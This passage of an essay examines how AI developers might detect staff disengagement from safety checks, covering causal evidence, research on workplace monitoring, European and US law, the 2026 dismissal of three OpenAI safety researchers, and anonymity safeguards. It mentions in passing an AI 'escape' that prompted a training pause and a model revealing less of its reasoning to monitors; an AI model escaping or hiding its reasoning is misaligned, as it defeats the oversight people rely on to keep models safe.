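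Payne and colleagues found a pattern that could have this explanation. They used the same 2007 survey as Bergman and colleagues, with 62 sites and different questions. Sites whose staff thought that problems got fixed promptly had fewer of the more serious environmental releases, with correlations of −0.27 for the year before the survey and −0.29 for the year after. Prompt repairs may prevent releases, and releases may also make staff doubt that problems get fixed. But the same two correlations would appear if some sites were better run than others year after year.

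Hamaker and colleagues address this by separating each team's long-run level from its ups and downs. Their model tests whether a team has more failures than usual after its climate has been worse than usual for that team. This requires at least three rounds of measurement, which few companies have for teams that still exist in the same form. The model also cannot control for a cause that changes over time. A launch deadline can make Ruth's team both gloomier and more prone to failures than usual, and the model could again show this as an effect of climate.

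### Changing something and seeing what happens

Better evidence comes from a change whose timing doesn't depend on how teams are doing, such as a new measure that a company introduces in stages. Suppose Ruth's company has 40 evaluation teams and wants to know whether overload makes them miss faults. It could cap the number of versions each team checks in a month, starting with ten teams chosen at random and adding another ten each quarter. Meanwhile, it would plant faults in all 40 teams' evaluations. In the second quarter, 20 teams would have the cap. All 40 would face the same launch, so the launch could not explain a difference between the teams with the cap and those without it.

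The random order is important because if the company started with the teams that had missed the most faults, those teams would probably improve anyway. An unusually bad quarter is often followed by a more normal one. The company should also survey all the teams on the same dates. As Bergman and colleagues note, a safety survey is itself a small intervention, because it signals that management may be interested in the answers.

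If capped teams missed fewer faults in this experiment, the company would know that the cap works, but not whether disengagement had been causing the misses. The teams may have become more committed to the work, or they may simply have had time to finish it.

A sudden change from outside can serve a similar purpose to an experiment. Suppose a data centre outage halves one department's evaluation work for a month, while a department using another data centre works as normal. If the share of planted faults that staff miss falls from 30% to 20% in the first department and from 28% to 26% in the second, the lighter workload may account for 8 points of the first department's 10-point fall. This assumes that both departments would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so the company should check that they followed similar trends before the outage. OpenAI's pause in training in September would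 be much less suitable, because the escape that led to it probably also changed how carefully people worked.

### Warnings that are not causes

A sign can be useful as a warning even if it causes nothing. In the example where climate has no effect on failures, teams with low scores still have more failures in the next period, so a company could reasonably use the scores to decide where to look. But raising every team's score with a retreat or a talk from the chief executive would prevent no failures. If a launch caused both Ruth's thin notes and the extra incidents, ordering her to write longer notes will take up her time without making the model safer, but reducing the number of versions might help.

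In that example, a company with complete records would not need the climate score even as a warning, because current failures already provide all the information the score does. But few companies can count on complete records. Anthropic, for example, discovered its first 2026 incident late. If Ruth's colleagues have seen failures that nobody logged, their low scores may be the first sign executives get. Before trying to improve the team's morale, the executives should then ask what it has seen.

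## What an employer may watch, and what watching does

Executives who want to know what a team has seen can ask its members or go through their messages and logs. An AI developer already holds most of what its staff write and approve at work, and it could have its own models search all of it every night.

The public has an interest in someone checking that safety work is done, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, who can't see whether Ruth read her fifty transcripts. Airlines record cockpit conversations for a similar reason, and few passengers would want them to stop.

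Staff have an interest in privacy, because work accounts also contain messages to doctors and partners. They have an interest in fair treatment, because even a good sign of withdrawal can be wrong more often than right. They also need to be able to disagree with their employer about safety without losing their jobs. The public needs this too, because it relies on engineers to say when a test is inadequate. Monitoring that makes staff afraid to speak up can therefore make the public less safe, even if it catches some people who skip their checks.

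### Whether watching makes people more careful

Daniel Ravid, Jerod White and colleagues pooled 94 independent samples, totalling 23,461 people, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2023). They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance. Monitored workers were more stressed, whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes when their employer was open about the monitoring and intruded less.

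Monitoring has small effects on average. Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined 70 samples in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (2022). Monitoring correlated with stress at 0.11 and with performance at −0.01. The first correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress, so most of that variation has other causes. Monitoring could also help performance in some jobs and harm it in others, which would average out near zero.

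*Stripped of Agency* (Chase Thiel, Julena Bonner and colleagues, 2023) examined whether monitoring stops people from breaking rules. In a survey of more than 100 US employees, those whose employers monitored them reported more rule-breaking, such as taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions and working slowly on purpose. This may be because employers choose to monitor the workplaces where people break the most rules, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who believed they were under surveillance cheated more than the others.

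They were also more likely to hold the person overseeing the surveillance responsible for their own behaviour, which is close to what Bandura called displacing responsibility. People who felt fairly treated were less likely to react this way. However, the experiment used a short task for a stranger, which is very different from a career in AI safety, and it does not show how long the effect lasts.

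The best evidence on safety steps partly contradicts this. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Bradley Staats, Hengchen Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units that tracked whether each caregiver washed their hands. Compliance rose sharply when the tracking began, then gradually declined over three and a half years. When some units stopped tracking individuals, their compliance fell below the level before tracking began. Perhaps caregivers had come to wash their hands because they were being tracked, and had less reason to once the tracking stopped.

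Ruth's company could probably get her to open every transcript by logging whether she does. The logging might not get her to read them carefully, and if the company later stopped logging, she might open fewer than she did before it began.

Watching can also lead workers to hide useful behaviour. Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) describes a mobile phone factory in China where workers had found better ways to do their jobs but hid them when managers were looking. When he put curtains around some production lines, their output rose by 10% to 15%. The study measured output rather than safety, and a shortcut in phone assembly is less worrying than one in a sabotage test. But an engineer who has found a better way to choose transcripts might also keep it to herself if a dashboard rewards only the official way.

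### Counting waivers and timing reviews

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's own version of it allow employers to monitor staff under certain conditions. Roughly, the employer must need the data for a specific purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it (necessity), and the benefit must outweigh the harm to the people monitored (proportionality). The employer must also tell staff what it collects and why, and it generally can't reuse the data for an unrelated purpose.

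The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses an example to explain necessity in its *Data protection and monitoring workers*. An employer finds that a few remote workers started later than they recorded, and responds by giving senior managers access to automatic webcam images of staff. This probably breaks the law, because the employer could have compared the timesheets with login times and asked the workers to explain any differences.

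An employer also needs a legal basis for monitoring. Consent seldom works, according to the ICO, because workers may feel unable to refuse. A developer might instead claim a legal obligation, but it would have to identify a specific legal duty that makes the monitoring necessary. Laws that require a developer to assess its models don't obviously require it to track how long its reviewers take. Most developers would have to rely on legitimate interests, which means showing that they have a genuine interest, that the monitoring is necessary for it, and that workers' rights don't outweigh it.

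The UK has recently relaxed some of these rules. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Cyber Security*, new "recognised" legitimate interests took effect on 5 February 2026. An employer relying on one of these can skip the balancing of interests. They cover purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, so they probably wouldn't help a company that only wants to know whether its evaluators are still paying attention.

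Counting waivers by team should usually meet all the conditions. Staff already file waivers, the count need not name anyone, and the company can show each team its own figures. The company should tell staff about the count before starting it and keep the figures out of decisions on pay. But if Ruth is the only person on her team who reads transcripts, a count of the team's transcript waivers is a count of hers, and data protection law still applies to it even if her name is left out.

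Timing individual reviews is harder to justify, judging by a French case about warehouse workers. In December 2023, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's warehouse company €32 million over its monitoring of workers (*Employee monitoring*, 2024). Workers carried scanners that recorded each item they handled. Amazon used the data for an indicator called "Stow Machine Gun", which signalled an error if a worker stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one. Two others recorded pauses of ten minutes or more and pauses of one to ten minutes. CNIL considered all three illegal, partly because workers might have to justify any interruption.

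Amazon appealed, and France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled on 23 December 2025 that the three indicators were lawful. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), the court found that they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' rights. But it agreed that Amazon should not have kept them all for 31 days for various purposes, and it reduced the fine to €15 million.

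PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the French court accepted the speed indicator because it helped Amazon find and correct storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular pace. A flag on a reviewer who approves 2,000 lines of code in 40 seconds could serve the same purpose if it only prompts a colleague to look at the code again. It would be harder to defend if it counted against the reviewer, because a fast approval can have an innocent explanation. Courts elsewhere in Europe could be stricter.

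The ruling on storage creates a bigger difficulty, because a company can't see that someone is disengaging without earlier figures to compare. If Amazon couldn't justify keeping detailed individual figures for 31 days, an AI developer will struggle to justify keeping them for a year. CNIL thought weekly statistics for each worker were enough to assess performance and plan training. A developer could go further, keeping only monthly team figures and deleting the individual times. It would then probably miss Ruth's decline from fifty transcripts to two if her colleagues were as careful as ever.

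Planting faults and re-examining a sample of finished work would intrude less than timing everyone, and would give better evidence of whether the checks work. Under the necessity condition, the company should explain why those methods are not enough before it starts recording review times. Staff can ask for the data an employer holds on them (ICO, 2023), so Ruth could obtain her review times and challenge them.

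### Reading the mood of messages

Some software estimates from people's chat messages whether they are happy, frustrated or angry. A company could use it to look for disengaged staff, but tone is a poor guide to effort. Ruth could send cheerful messages while she skips her transcripts, and the gloomiest person on the team may be the most careful. Chat messages also include much that is unrelated to safety practice. The ICO warns that a bank that monitors all its email could capture messages to union representatives or occupational health staff, for which the law requires an additional justification.

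A Romanian company monitored an engineer's messages for about a week, including some to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for using his work account privately. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, because its courts had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A rule against private use of a work account therefore doesn't entitle an employer to read everything in it.

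The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines from that month limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, so software that analyses only the words in a message is not covered. A developer that analysed voices in video meetings to infer staff's emotions would probably be breaking the law. The safety exception is unlikely to cover "AI safety" work, because the Commission interprets it as protecting people's life and health. The Commission also considers systems that detect burnout at work to be prohibited.

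Text analysis could still count as high-risk under the Act, since Annex III lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Employers that use such a system will have to tell the affected workers and their representatives first and assign people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, data protection law is the main limit on mood analysis of text. A spreadsheet that counts waivers is not an AI system, so the Act doesn't apply to it.

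### Looking for a leak

A company that suspects a leak has a stronger case for looking at particular people's messages. The theft of an AI model or its design could endanger the public as well as the company's profits. A leak inquiry also begins with a specific event, so the company can limit its search to a few people and a few weeks.

An employer investigating a leak cannot be fully open about its monitoring, because a warning would let the leaker delete the evidence. The UK regulator accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, and expects a senior person to authorise it. A company can still tell all its staff in advance what might trigger secret monitoring and what investigators may look at. The investigators should not report to the suspects' managers and should delete whatever turns out to be irrelevant.

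The limit on reuse matters especially here. An investigator who searches Ruth's messages for a leaked document may find that she called the chief executive reckless. If that remark reaches the person who decides on her promotion, the leak inquiry has become a check on her opinions.

Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally prevents employers from asking to see employees' personal social media, which the section defines to include text and instant messages. An employer may ask for messages it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, but may use them only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

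### What US law protects

The United States has no general federal law on workplace monitoring comparable to the GDPR, but the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". Employers may not spy on such activity or give the impression of doing so. Supervisors, including many senior researchers who manage others, do not have this right.

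The act protects people who try to improve their working conditions, so it may not protect those who worry mainly about the public. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the act did not protect two nurses' call to a state hotline about a nursing home that was too hot for its residents. The Board found that the nurses were concerned about the residents and not about their own conditions. On that reasoning, two engineers who complain that a sabotage test is too easy may have no protection. They would have a better case if they complained that release dates leave evaluators too little time to do their jobs.

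Whistleblower protection depends on what someone reports and to whom. California's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of law to the government or inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the code doesn't cover reports of serious dangers that break no law, such as a company releasing a model after its own tests show that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 fills part of that gap for catastrophic risks and includes an anonymous reporting channel.

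Neither law gives staff a general right to discuss secrets with outside experts. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher at an independent safety organisation is neither, so an employee who thinks such a researcher is best able to judge a danger needs the company's permission to share the secret.

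### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dismissals to an article that The Information published a month earlier. The article claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed them in simultaneous meetings.

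OpenAI says the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement carried by Financial Express (*OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*), the company said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

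All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

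Wang was told she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says that she had asked OpenAI to remove this access nearly a year earlier, that she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and that she reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem but did not explain what was.

The published evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but it has not said what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot check its claim. The disappearing messages could have shown that Balesni and Korbak broke the rules or that they kept to them. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy to be allowed to say so. This detail favours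 the company, which had evidently tolerated his public criticism for a while.

Both explanations could be partly true, since a company can find a real breach of its rules and still treat a critic more harshly than other staff. OpenAI could test this internally by checking how it treated other staff who used Signal for work or set messages to disappear, which Korbak describes as normal security practice in Silicon Valley. If dozens of people did the same and kept their jobs, the company would need to explain why it treated these cases differently.

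Whatever the reasons for them, the dismissals may discourage others from speaking up. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three said in their letter they feared that communications about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement. Korbak later told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear is plausible as long as staff don't know exactly what led to the dismissals.

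Similar questions arose earlier, in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, relays Aschenbrenner's claim that interviewers also asked him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. If that is accurate, the inquiry covered much more than who had received the document.

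### How a search for the disengaged finds critics

By all accounts of the case, Korbak, Balesni and Wang were not disengaged. Balesni wrote a proposal that companies should keep their models' reasoning visible and took it to a board member, which is unusually active participation in safety. OpenAI was looking for a leak, and there is no evidence that it was looking for staff who had withdrawn from safety practice. But a system built to find such staff could easily pick out people like these three.

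Critics and disengaged staff can look similar in workplace records. Both may write gloomy messages and miss a sign-off, although the critic does so because she objects to it and the disengaged employee because she has stopped caring. Critics may also contact more outsiders and challenge more decisions, so software that looks for unusual behaviour is more likely to flag them than someone who quietly does less.

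Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 50 are disengaged, 50 are outspoken critics who do careful work, and 900 are neither. It uses software that flags staff who write negative messages. Critics write more of these messages, so the software flags 80% of the critics, 40% of the disengaged and 5% of everyone else (these rates are invented).

| | Staff | Flagged | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
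| Disengaged | 50 | 20 | 19% |
| Outspoken critics | 50 | 40 | 38% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 45 | 43% |

The company would flag two critics for every disengaged person. This can do damage even if nobody intends it. If managers speak to everyone on the list about their attitude, the critics will learn to write more cheerfully. Next year the software will flag fewer people, and the company may conclude that morale has improved when the critics are only giving fewer warnings.

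Measures of the work itself are less likely to confuse staff who criticize the company with staff who are withdrawing from safety practice. A critic who reads her transcripts carefully will catch the faults planted in them, even if she is rude about the launch schedule.

### Safeguards and how they fail

Reporting results by team protects individuals only if the teams are large enough. Companies therefore set a minimum group size, often five or ten, and don't report results for smaller groups. A higher minimum protects people better but hides more teams' results. With a minimum of ten, Ruth's team of five would never see its own result. With a minimum of five it would, but if the average were 1.0, everyone would know that all five members had given the lowest possible answer.

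A minimum group size also doesn't prevent people from comparing two results. Suppose a company with a minimum of eight reports that nine people on a team average 4.0 on a five-point question. One person leaves, and the company reissues the same survey's results for the eight who remain, who average 4.375. Both groups are large enough to report, but anyone can work out what the ninth person answered:

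9 × 4.0 = 36

8 × 4.375 = 35

36 − 35 = 1

The person who left gave the lowest score. A manager who knows who left now knows what that person thought, and may be writing them a reference. If the eight who stayed had taken a new survey instead, the subtraction would be unreliable, because some of them might have changed their answers.

Rounding to one decimal place does not help, because the only whole-number totals that fit the resulting averages of 4.0 and 4.4 are still 36 and 35. Rounding to whole numbers would hide the answer, since both averages become 4, but it would also hide most changes worth knowing about.

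The same problem arises when one group contains another. If the company publishes results for a department of 14 and for a team of 9 within it, a reader can calculate the average of the other five, even though five is below the minimum. The company can avoid this by fixing the groups on the day of the survey, never reissuing results after someone leaves, and checking that no two published groups differ by fewer people than the minimum.

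An employer could also add random error to each group's average, a method called differential privacy. With a common setting (a privacy parameter of 1), the error on a five-point question would typically be about 0.6 points for a group of nine, which is larger than most differences between teams. For a department of 100, it would be about 0.06 points. The method therefore works well for large groups, which need the protection least.

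Keeping monitoring data apart from performance reviews addresses a different danger. US airlines have a well-tested version of this separation. They analyse data from routine flights to find unsafe trends, and usually only a "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, can connect a flight to its crew. Federal Aviation Administration regulations bar the agency from using data from approved programmes to punish airlines or their employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An AI developer could give a similar role to someone whom staff choose and executives can't dismiss unilaterally.

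Exceptions weaken this separation. An executive may ask the gatekeeper for names after a serious incident, and a court or regulator may demand the records. A manager who has seen an individual's figures will still know them at the annual review. Deleting individual data early is safer than promising not to look at it, but it leaves the company with less evidence if somebody later disputes what happened.

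Staff can also agree on the measures beforehand. The agreement needs to be collective, because individual consent means little when refusing could harm someone's career. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a legal say over technical systems that can monitor their behaviour or performance, even if the employer bought them for another purpose. An AI developer elsewhere could hold a vote or let elected representatives choose the measures. But a majority may accept monitoring that mainly exposes a minority, such as the few people who talk to outside researchers.

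Those people need written rules on whom they may talk to, about what and through which channels. In October, Anthropic gave METR staff what it called employee-like access to its systems. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. An employee can follow such a rule without guessing, and an investigator can check whether she did. The rule would not protect someone who believed the danger lay in the architecture itself, the subject Balesni and Korbak had been raising at OpenAI.
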